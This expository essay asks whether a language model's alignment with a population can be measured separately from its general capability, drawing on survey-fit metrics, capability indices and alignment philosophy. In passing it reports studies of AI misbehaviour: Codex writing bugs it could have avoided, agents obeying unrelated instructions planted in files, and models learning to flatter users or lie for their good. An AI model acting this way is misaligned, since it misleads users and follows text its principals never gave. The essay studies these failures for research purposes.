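# Whether a language model's alignment with a population can be assessed separately from its general capability

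## Background: models, tests of capability, and populations

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chat assistants are language models with further training. A model's alignment with a population is how closely its behaviour fits the judgments of a defined group of people, such as the adults of one country or only those over sixty. General capability is what a model's scores on many tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming have in common. Researchers publish scores for both, but it is an open question how much information a model's alignment score adds to its capability score.

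Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has been offered a better job in another city, but her widowed father can no longer manage alone and she doesn't know what she owes him. The assistant suggests that she take the job, arrange paid care, and phone every Sunday. Users in Country A, where most people think ageing parents should not hold back their grown children, would find this sensible, but users in Country B, where most people think a daughter should take her father in, may find it cold or faintly insulting.

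There are at least three possible explanations for the misfit in Country B. The model may lack knowledge because its training text contained little about family life there, so the reply overlooks what the neighbours would think, or a law that obliges children to support their parents. It may have the knowledge but still lean the other way because its training rewarded that style of advice. Or the misfit may have been unavoidable, because any single reply to this question sides with somebody, and a reply written for Country B would not have suited Country A. A more capable model would probably have the missing knowledge, but it would not necessarily lean less.

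(Safety researchers often use "alignment" for something else. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, mean by it that a system is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and they note that such a system can still fail because its capabilities are limited.)

### Training stages, and whose judgments enter

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Using a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. This training does not reward good advice. How a sentence about family duty continues depends on who is writing it, so a model that predicts well has to reflect how different kinds of people write on the subject. A base model can therefore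 continue text in many voices. If it is given the opening of a newspaper column from Country B, it will continue in the same voice as well as its data allow.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with imitation, training the model on examples of good replies. Then come comparisons. Annotators read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. In the standard version the scores have to satisfy

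P(annotator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(x) - r(y)))

as closely as possible. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies earn high scores.

If 60% of annotators prefer "take the job" and 40% prefer "stay with your father", the score gap that fits this formula is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The minority's preference is reflected only in the size of that gap. An assistant trained under pressure to earn high scores will recommend the job more than 60% of the time, and nearly always if the pressure is strong. Developers commonly limit this pressure by penalising drift from the earlier model, so how often the assistant still gives the minority's answer depends on how large they make the penalty. Even if a reward model reproduces its annotators' preferences accurately, training on it can produce an assistant that gives only the majority's answer.

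Some methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Much post-training also rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. This raises test scores but has little to do with anyone's opinions. Post-training can therefore change both a model's capability and its leanings, which is one reason to expect the two to be hard to tell apart.

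As for whose judgments enter, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, sort the people involved by their role:

- Data subjects wrote the web text that makes up most of the base model's training data, many of them without knowing that developers would use it.
- Developers decide which text to keep and what to train for, and their own values enter through choices as dull as the definition of a quality filter.
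- Annotators supply the rankings that stand for "human preferences" in post-training, although the managers and clients who commission the work often decide which values to prioritise.
- End users have little influence over design, though they can sometimes fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) or give it a store of personal information.

The father in the example belongs to another group, people who are affected by a model but never use it. Developers do not usually recruit any of these groups to be a representative sample of a country's adults. If a model's answers fit some national population, representative sampling is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

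### General capability as a summary number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most of the others, so a single number can summarize their scores. The usual technique for finding this number is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. Its share of the total variance indicates how much of the difference between models one number can capture.

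*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied the technique to 77 openly available models from 21 families. The first component was a weighted average of all the scores, which the paper calls general capability. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

More recent work on stronger models finds a similar structure. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue, which gives its variance in units of a single benchmark, is 9.53, implying about twelve benchmarks in total (9.53 divided by 0.794). The paper also ran a parallel analysis, which keeps only the components larger than random data would produce. Only the first component exceeded its threshold, which was 1.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive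 Abilities* (2026) used a related technique, factor analysis, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

The two techniques differ in one respect that matters for alignment. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out, factor analysis writes the table of scores B as

B = LF + E

where F holds each model's capabilities, L holds the strength with which each benchmark depends on them, and E holds errors specific to a benchmark. Principal component analysis has no E. The quirks of particular tests, for instance an answer format that some models botch, can leak into the capability estimate. Anyone who then subtracts "capability" from an alignment score may subtract some of those quirks along with it.

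A large general factor also reflects the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the coherence of its ten benchmarks partly as a limitation, because this coherence suggests that many of them measure the same thing. Most questions on standard benchmarks have right answers, so a factor extracted from them gives no direct information about what people in Country B think of a daughter who moves away.

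The closest to an exception is *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), which scored models on eight Danish-language scenarios. One component again explained 75% of the variance, and the scenario that contributed most to it contained Danish citizenship tests. So factual knowledge about Denmark seems to correlate with performance on other Danish-language tasks. The models are now old, and passing a citizenship test is different from giving advice that Danes would welcome. But the result makes it more likely that models become less ignorant of a population as they improve, at least for populations that have produced plenty of text.

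The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a current example of a summary number. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected score. Epoch estimates the index values jointly with each benchmark's difficulty and the steepness of its curve, so models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between values are meaningful. Epoch leaves out Elo-style rankings such as WebDev Arena, which are based on people's votes between competing outputs, because every benchmark has to yield a score between 0 and 1. The index therefore excludes one kind of preference data, though only for a technical reason.

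Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two successors now lead the index. They also lead a rival composite, with Fable 5.2 first, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

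Small gaps at the top deserve little weight. A table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06, with a 90% interval from 158.72 to 164.44, and Claude Opus 5 at 161.59, with an interval that covers almost the same range. (Values also drift when Epoch refits the index to new results, which may be why Sol has 161 in one place and 162 in another.)

A model's single index value can also hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. This means Astra's mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with an overall value of 170, while its software results match an overall value of 164. A high index value also does not guarantee good performance on tasks outside the benchmarks. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on real work from Epoch's office, and none met the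 standard Epoch set for an employee. If the index can be a poor guide to office work, there is no reason to trust it as a guide to family duty without checking.

### Opinion distributions and the distance between them

Assessing a model's alignment with a population requires a way to compare the two. Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. In Country A, 30% answer yes and 70% answer no. In Country B, 70% answer yes and 30% answer no. These shares are the two countries' opinion distributions. We can get a model's distribution by asking it the same question 100 times and counting its answers. Suppose it answers yes 20 times and no 80 times.

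Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two such distributions. For the model and each country:

- Country A: ½ × (|0.20 - 0.30| + |0.80 - 0.70|) = 0.10
- Country B: ½ × (|0.20 - 0.70| + |0.80 - 0.30|) = 0.50

A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all. The distance of 0.50 means half of the model's answers would have to switch from no to yes to match Country B.

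The measure also shows how much misfit is unavoidable. Because the two countries are 0.40 apart, a model's distances to A and B must add up to at least 0.40, and no single set of answers can be closer than 0.20 to both. The model above has a total of 0.60, so some of its misfit was avoidable. With 40% yes answers, it would still have been 0.10 from Country A but only 0.30 from Country B. From there, it could move closer to one country only by moving further from the other.

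Even if a model matched the survey's distribution of answers, the woman with the job offer would receive only one reply. A model that matched Country B perfectly would still give 30% of its answers there against taking the father in.

### Default and steered alignment

The model's distances of 0.10 and 0.50 measure its default alignment, which is how well its behaviour fits a population when the prompt doesn't name that population. Steered alignment is the fit after someone instructs or trains the model to represent the population. Suppose the same model is told to answer as adults in Country B would, and it answers yes 65 times out of 100. Its steered distance to Country B is 0.05, compared with 0.50 by default. A leaning in the model's default answers then explains the original misfit better than ignorance of Country B does, at least on this question.

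Whether a model's fit counts as default or steered depends on the wording of the prompt and on the model's training. If the woman writes in the language of Country B without mentioning the country, the reply counts as default behaviour, even if the language shifts it. If a company fine-tunes a version of the model on Country B's survey answers, that version's fit is steered.

Whether default or steered alignment matters more depends on how the model is used. Most people who ask for advice name no population, so they get the model's default leanings. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents relies on steering. General capability may also affect the two differently. Predicting how a named population would answer is a task with a checkable result, much like a benchmark, so stronger models should be better at it. This argument doesn't apply to the default, because a model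 could become much more capable and keep the same leanings.

### Three senses of "separately"

The claim that a language model's alignment with a population is separate from its general capability can mean that a model could in principle have one without the other, that different procedures can measure them, or that they vary independently across existing models. The first two can be true when the third is false. For example, a tall person can be light, and height and weight are measured with different instruments, but taller people still tend to be heavier.

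An argument or a single constructed case is enough to show that alignment with a population and general capability could vary independently in principle. A program that ignores the question and answers yes with probability 0.7 fits Country B perfectly on the survey item above, but it cannot add two numbers. A capable model can also fit Country B well under one instruction and badly under another, with no change in its abilities. Such cases are admittedly easy to construct. The random program would not help the woman with the job offer, because advice that suits her requires some command of language and some knowledge of her circumstances.

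A capability benchmark compares a model's answers with a key, while an alignment score compares them with a population's judgments. But both scores can depend on the same skill. A model that mishandles multiple-choice questions will lose points on a mathematics test and also give distorted answers to a survey. Experiments can check for this by keeping the model fixed and changing the format, the wording or the order of the options, to see whether the alignment score changes when it shouldn't.

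Testing statistically whether capability and alignment vary independently across existing models requires a capability value and an alignment score for each of many models. The result can depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch's table runs from early systems such as LLaMA-7B, at 96, to models above 160. Over that range, capability and alignment could correlate merely because the weakest models fail to follow the question, and the correlation might vanish among models between 155 and 165. Developers can also change the pattern by changing how they post-train models, so a correlation among the models of 2026 would not show that the two properties must go together.

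## Inability and inclination as two causes of failure

If an assistant gives a user in Country B advice that her neighbours would find cold, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge of Country B or had enough knowledge but was inclined to answer differently. OpenAI researchers faced a similar problem with Codex, a language model further trained on public computer code. Codex often wrote programs with bugs, and the researchers suspected that it could have avoided some of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore proposed a definition of misalignment that depends on what a model is able to do.

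### Misalignment relative to capability

Suppose a model outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A. Under the definition, the model is "intent misaligned" if it is

- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues offer these only as sufficient conditions, so a model that does not meet one of them may still be misaligned in some other way.

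A model is capable of a task, in the broad sense used here, if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or altering its internals directly. The technique must draw out an existing ability rather than add a new one. A model is also capable of a task if it can do something else that requires the task. For example, a model that reliably repairs off-by-one errors must be able to recognise them.

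To apply the definition, the researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems. They put three worked examples before each problem, either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after good examples, lack of skill could not explain all the bugs. A more natural explanation is that Codex had learned to continue text in the same style, and sloppy code is usually followed by more sloppy code.

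The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that the model could easily learn to detect the instruction, which the second condition requires. The buggy examples might also have confused the model, leaving it unable to write good code after them. The researchers considered this unlikely because Codex's training data contained plenty of bad code.

If two models give the woman in Country B the same poor advice, but only the stronger one could have written something that suited her, then only the stronger one meets the definition's conditions for misalignment. A model could even become misaligned through an upgrade that left all its replies unchanged. The definition makes sense as a way of finding the cause of a failure, though it would be a strange way to grade behaviour. A total variation distance, by contrast, is the same for both models if their answers are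 the same.

The idea behind the definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His example is an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it believes she likes apples. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it is trying to do what she wants and is mistaken only about her tastes. By the same standard, an assistant that tried to help the woman but knew nothing about Country B would be aligned with her, though bad at helping. Chen and colleagues replace intent with tests of capability because it is unclear in what sense a language model tries to do anything.

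In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for the related orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He allows that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal. The thesis therefore supports separability in principle, at least for models capable enough to represent what a population wants. But it concerns which agents are possible, so it doesn't show how capability and alignment vary among the models that companies actually train, where the two could be strongly correlated.

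### Evidence from single users

Two studies from 2026 measured capability and alignment separately for models acting for one user. This is easier than measuring them for a population because a single user has one goal, which the experimenter can write down.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *No More, No Less* from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They moved necessary information out of each task's instructions and hid it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a file. Next to this information, called the cue, they placed a distractor, which is an instruction unrelated to the user's request. In one task, the user wants to recover data from a damaged database. The cue explains what is wrong with the database file, and the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's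 kernel version.

The study then combines two rates. Cue utilization U is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it could already solve with the full instruction. Distraction resistance R is the share of runs in which the agent sees the distractor and leaves it alone. Task alignment is the product:

T = U × R

Restricting U to solvable tasks removes much of the effect of capability. Multiplying by R prevents an agent from scoring well by obeying or ignoring everything it reads.

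GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and 62% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and 56%. But GPT-5.5's task alignment was only 23%, while Opus 4.7's was 72%. This gap came from the distractors. GPT-5.5 used the cues slightly better (85% against 77%) but resisted only 27% of the distractors, while Opus 4.7 resisted 94%. In the database task, both models used the cue, but GPT-5.5 treated the kernel version as part of the job, while Opus 4.7 noted that the user had not asked for it.

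In the published scores for the study's ten models, the correlation between capability and task alignment is 0.34. Without Opus 4.7 it is -0.30, so the overall figure is not very reliable. Of the two components of task alignment, cue utilization correlates with capability at 0.75 and distraction resistance at only 0.22. As models get better at the tasks, they seem to get better at finding and using information, but much less so, if at all, at ignoring irrelevant instructions. With ten models, this is only suggestive.

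The study does not establish that GPT-5.5 was able to resist the distractors but disinclined to, because it included no separate test of whether the models could tell which instructions were relevant. If GPT-5.5 could not tell, it fails the second condition of the Codex definition, and its low score reflects an inability.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied an earlier stage, in which the assistant has to find out what the user wants. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full situation and has to infer it.) A second language model plays the user. It knows the complete request but starts with something vague. For instance, a user who wants a particular toy excavator says only that she needs something to keep him busy. The assistant can ask questions for up to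 15 turns and decides when to stop. After each turn, in a separate conversation hidden from the user, it ranks 15 possible requests, one of which is right. The main score depends on the right request's rank when the assistant stops, from 0 for the bottom to 1 for the top.

The researchers tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and Terminal-Bench tasks. With the vaguest requests, the models ranked the right option first in only 22% to 32% of cases, depending on the domain. For professional work, capability explained 43% of the variance in ranking scores between models, a component unrelated to capability explained 39%, and 18% was unexplained. For Terminal-Bench, the shares were 50%, 39% and 11%. In shopping, the models scored between 81% and 88% on the fully specified task, yet their ranking scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

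These results suggest that doing a task differs from identifying it, but the exact shares are uncertain. The sample has only fourteen models, and the evidence for the separate component is weaker in professional work (p = 0.055) than on Terminal-Bench (p = 0.017). In both domains, the capability scores came from Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, while the alignment runs used the lowest reasoning setting available. If the leaderboard scores were obtained with more reasoning, the mismatch would make capability look less important than it is. The models tested on shopping may also differ in ability in ways that an easy test doesn't measure. Better evidence for the separate component is that, after Dai and colleagues removed the effect of capability, models that ranked high in one domain still tended to rank high in the others.

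Human volunteers also took the assistant's place for five of the shopping items. When the models read these conversations and then chose a product, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. So the models could work out what the user wanted from a good conversation but did not conduct good conversations themselves. This could again be an inability to ask useful questions or a habit of stopping early, as GPT-5.4 usually stopped after about two turns. Fine-tuning a small model on 500 conversations raised its accuracy from 15.2% to 19.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 23.6%. Under the Codex definition, such gains are evidence of a latent ability, but they are modest, and the training may have taught the model something new.

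### Three measurements for a population

For a population, the Codex definition suggests measuring prediction as well as default and steered fit. Prediction is how accurately the model states the group's answers when asked for them. All three can be scored as 1 minus the average total variation distance across a survey's questions, so 1 is a perfect match. Here are invented scores for one model and two groups.

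| Group | Prediction | Default fit | Steered fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| H | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The model's default answers fit the two groups equally badly, but default fit alone doesn't show that the causes differ. The model can state G's opinions almost perfectly and comes close to them when told to, so ignorance doesn't explain why its default answers differ from G's. For H, the model has little knowledge to use, and its prediction score is only 0.6. In the surveys used by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, giving every option the same share produces an average distance of 0.363, or a score of about 0.64. If H's survey is similar, the model does slightly worse than a guess made with no knowledge of H.

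The remedies differ too. G's members could name their group in the prompt, or the developer could change the model's post-training. Neither would help H much until the model had better information about H.

A good prediction proves that a model has the ability, but a model with the ability can still predict badly, which complicates this diagnosis. A different prompt might bring out knowledge of H that the first one missed, and a model trained to avoid generalising about religious or ethnic groups might give vague estimates even if it could give better ones. Adding examples to the prompt is a common way to check. Meister and colleagues found that five examples of a group's actual survey results improved the fit of almost every model they tested. However, the examples contain information about the group, so the improvement may come from them rather than from knowledge the model already had.

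The other complication concerns the Codex definition's second condition. When a prompt names no group, the model may be unable to tell that the user belongs to G. If its default answers then fit G poorly, they don't count as intent misalignment under the definition, however well the model knows G. The answers still lean away from G, and G's members still get advice that doesn't suit them. But calling this a failure requires a reason why the model should have favoured G over other groups without being asked.

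### Describing a group and simulating it

Prediction and steered fit might seem to measure almost the same thing, because a model that knows G's opinions should be able to answer as G's members would. In practice they can be far apart. Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting an opinion distribution out of a model that has been told to represent a group:

- The model states the percentages directly.
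- The model writes out a sequence of 30 individual answers.
- The researcher reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer option as its next word.

The average distance from the real groups was 0.226 to 0.291 for stated percentages, 0.278 to 0.328 for written sequences, and 0.455 to 0.550 for next-word probabilities, which is worse than the blind guess at 0.363. Part of the disadvantage of sequences is noise, since even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Noise can't explain the result for next-word probabilities. These are concentrated on one or two options, which greatly increases the distance. Even a model that correctly identified each group's most popular answer and always gave it would have a distance of about 0.71.

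The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found the same gap. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, isolated it with tasks that required no knowledge of a population. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it made almost no errors.

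They then took 100 opinion questions from surveys of US adults and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 invented respondents, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution. When they instead asked GPT-4o once for the percentages, its estimate was 0.22 away. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer every time. A real respondent would also mostly repeat the same answer, but an invented one with six traits represents many real people who disagree with each other, and the combined answers leave out that disagreement.

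Post-training appears to cause much of this. Jang and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-2, through training and found that its error on artificial distributions rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after the last stage. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base models were 0.25 to 0.27 away from the real answers and the post-trained ones were 0.37 to 0.46 away. When they estimated the percentages, the post-trained version did better in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all at 0.142.

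The base models were not good simulators by this measure, since a blind guess was 0.271 away. They did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses, and they more accurately reproduced which groups differ from which. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Only the leading developers can check whether the pattern holds for their strongest models, because the base versions are not public.

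The gap between describing a group's opinions and simulating them is narrower when the task is to identify the most common answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The models' stated percentages and next-word probabilities favoured different answers on 37% of the questions, but neither method was clearly better at picking a country's most popular answer. The stated percentages did match the spread of real opinions more closely. In *BehaviorBench*, a 2026 benchmark of behavioural-science tasks, stated distributions tended to be more accurate than simulated ones, but models that were good at one were usually good at the other. Describing and simulating therefore have a good deal in common, though post-training can widen the gap between them.

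This adds another pattern to the table, in which a model might have a prediction score of 0.9 for some group but a steered fit of only 0.55. Neither ignorance nor the model's default leaning is a good explanation, since it predicts the group's answers well and has received a clear instruction. It probably can't produce a realistic spread of answers one at a time. This spoils a simulated survey, but a user who wants a single piece of advice in keeping with her group's majority view may not notice.

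### Whether knowing a population is itself a capability

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still deny that they separate alignment from capability. Knowing what people in Country B think about ageing parents is a capability, much like knowing their tax law. So are following an instruction to answer as they would and producing a realistic spread of answers. If fit with a population consists of such capabilities, an alignment score is just a capability score on an unusual subject. The task-alignment studies make this objection easier to defend, because Mavali and colleagues call task alignment a capability, and Dai and colleagues attribute the failures they found to missing interaction abilities.

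The objection is correct for prediction, and steered fit also depends mostly on ability. If a model has a poor steered fit with group H and nothing else is known, the result may show only that the model knows little about H.

Even so, knowing about H is a narrow ability, and general capability is a summary of many tests, few of which cover H. A model could gain ten points on Epoch's index by improving at mathematics and programming without learning anything about H. Calling both of them capabilities doesn't establish that they usually rise together, which would require measuring their correlation across models.

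The objection is weakest for default fit. The model in the table already predicts G's answers with a score of 0.9, so more knowledge about G could add very little. Naming G in the prompt raises its fit from 0.5 to 0.85 with no change to the model. A defender of the objection can reply that a capable enough model would not have needed the instruction. It would have inferred where the user lives from the language of the question or a remark about local law, and asked if it was unsure. The reply is fair wherever such clues exist, and it implies that some default misfit will shrink as models get better at using them.

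But users in Countries A and B can type the same question, with nothing in it to show where they are, and expect an immediate answer. However capable the model is, it can't tell which country the question came from, so which country its answers suit better depends on how the developer trained it.

If we say the model lacks the ability to answer as G would without a prompt, we have to count everything a model doesn't do as something it can't do. Alignment would then reduce to capability by definition, and G and H would get the same diagnosis, even though better data about H would help H and do almost nothing for G.

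## What it means to align a model with a population

The comparisons so far have used a group's survey answers as the standard. Survey answers are easy to count, but the woman with the job offer asked what to do, not what share of her neighbours would take her father in. A reply can suit the people of Country B in at least four ways, and a model can succeed at one while failing at another.

### Four targets

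- **Opinions.** The model answers as the group's members would. If 70% of Country B would take in a parent, so would 70% of the model's answers.
- **Preferences about answers.** The members like the replies they get. Someone who would take in her own father may still prefer a reply that discusses both choices to one that lectures her on duty.
- **Interests.** The replies make the members' lives go better, whether or not they enjoy reading them.
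- **Principles.** The model follows rules that the members could accept, even if some of them dislike what the rules imply in a particular case.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) gives a similar list for a single user. An AI could follow her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. Reproducing her opinions is not on the list. Gabriel is asking what an AI should do for someone, and reproducing her opinions seldom helps her much. It is useful mainly to people who want to study her, such as survey researchers.

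Gabriel objects to every target except the last. A model aligned with people's preferences would inherit their faults. People choose things that harm them, because of addiction or ignorance, and they have preferences about how others should live. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has never had much may ask for little. Using informed preferences corrects errors of fact but not bad aims. Using interests avoids the problem of self-harm, but stealing may be in someone's interest, and a list of everyone's interests doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Gabriel therefore favours principles, which can leave room for a user's wishes within limits.

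*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what matters to people and should not themselves be the target of alignment. Its example is a survey asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but that would not establish whether they think such a model is acceptable all things considered. Annotators in post-training often judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, which may have little to do with what they would want for themselves.

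Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people concerned should negotiate those norms. On their account, when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. By that standard, the assistant that told the woman to take the job and phone on Sundays gave a poor reply in Country A as well, even though most people there would have agreed with it.

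The targets also differ in how much they depend on capability. Researchers can collect people's opinions and ratings and compare a model with them. To serve people's interests, a model has to foresee the effects of its advice, so a more capable model should do better, other things being equal. Following principles also takes ability. Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits utilitarian theories better than theories of rights, and some moral theories require an agent that understands what a reason is. In 2020 he thought most existing systems could not meet that requirement. Language models have since made it much less of an obstacle, but they still have to interpret the principles they follow.

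*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case. It cites findings that, in a substantial portion of preference-labelling data, the principles conflict or favour neither reply. Readers can therefore learn only part of what a model will do from its developer's published principles. The rest appears in the replies the model generates in use, and an audit based on a fixed collection of other text can miss it.

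### A majority with a false belief

Suppose 70% of a population's adults believe that antibiotics cure colds. One of them has a cold and asks an assistant whether to take some pills left over from last year. (They won't help, because colds come from viruses and antibiotics work against bacteria.)

A model that reproduced the population's opinions would recommend the pills 70% of the time. A researcher simulating a health survey would want this, but it is bad advice. A model that always gave the correct answer would have a total variation distance of 0.70 from the population. If a developer corrected this misconception in a model, the model's capability would rise and its fit to the population would fall. A survey with many such questions could produce a negative correlation between capability and alignment solely because better models know more facts.

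Such questions are not rare. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median respondent in high-income countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Respondents also overestimated extreme poverty and misjudged the direction of most major development trends.

Preferences about answers could favor either an accurate reply or an agreeable one here. Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward agreement when they rate particular replies. A model trained on those ratings may then learn to endorse the pills. Informed preferences give a better result, since the user would be unlikely to want the pills if he knew they were useless. Researchers can approximate informed preferences by asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan accept this as an improvement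 but object that people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers, and that accuracy should not depend on anyone's preferences.

In this case the truth serves the user's interests, but it need not always do so. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients stick to it, so a model trained only on outcomes might learn to lie for people's good. Kazeev and Phan deal with this by making competence the objective and treating accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that a model may not violate, even for a better outcome. They would allow models to adapt to different populations only within these constraints.

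Principles also work well when people hold mistaken beliefs. A man who believes antibiotics work for colds can accept the rule that an assistant should state medical facts correctly, because he doesn't know that it contradicts his belief. Gabriel discusses a more general version of this idea, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. People behind the veil would seem to have little reason to want an assistant that confirmed their mistakes.

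### A majority that would deny rights to a minority

Suppose that 70% of a country's adults think members of a religious minority should not be allowed to teach in schools, and a head teacher asks an assistant to word a job advertisement so that members of that minority won't apply.

A model that matched the country's opinions would again be useful for describing the country and harmful as an adviser, but this time better information may not solve the problem. Some of the 70% might change their minds if they learned more about the minority, but others might not. Gabriel, following Hume, notes that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while having any aim at all. Training on ratings has the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm.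 One remedy they consider is to select annotators from the people the harm would affect most.

An interest-based target at least counts the minority's interests, since its members belong to the population. But excluding them can still increase the sum of interests if the majority is large and gains from it. Gabriel gives the example of a society that punishes an innocent scapegoat to avert violence, which may be in the society's collective interest but is still wrong.

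The fourth target gives the clearest answer, because members of the minority could reasonably reject a rule that bars them from a profession. Gabriel says developers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even when most of a society supports those practices. He thinks human rights are a promising source of constraints because people from different moral traditions accept them for different reasons. But human rights offer limited guidance, because the widely supported ones, rights against interference, rule out only certain actions. Rights to goods and services would give developers more to aim at but have much less support.

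Kazeev and Phan object that a fair procedure among people with bad values may just reproduce those values. The objection is serious for actual negotiations, in which a weak minority might accept a bad deal because the alternative is worse. It is weaker against a hypothetical agreement on terms that nobody could reasonably reject, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have in mind. But the terms of such an agreement depend almost entirely on what counts as reasonable, which no survey of the population can settle.

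The floor that Kazeev and Phan propose doesn't by itself determine what the assistant should do about the advertisement. They define the rule of law by how predictably and impersonally a state applies its rules, regardless of a statute's content, so a law that openly barred the minority from teaching might meet their definition. They don't require a model to carry out every lawful request, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

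Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic about current methods. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI (in which a model learns from a written list of principles) don't give a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy on moral questions where reasonable people disagree.

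So the target that handles the teaching case best is also the hardest to measure. Opinions can be measured without settling these questions, as long as nobody treats a close fit as an endorsement. The calculations below are about opinions.

### The choice of reference population

An alignment score also depends on whose opinions the researcher uses as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion. One survey can supply all three, but a country's average and the figure for its under-30s are different standards, and a model can be close to one and far from the other.

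If the groups do not overlap and together include everyone, the whole is their weighted sum:

P(y) = Σ w_g P(y | g)

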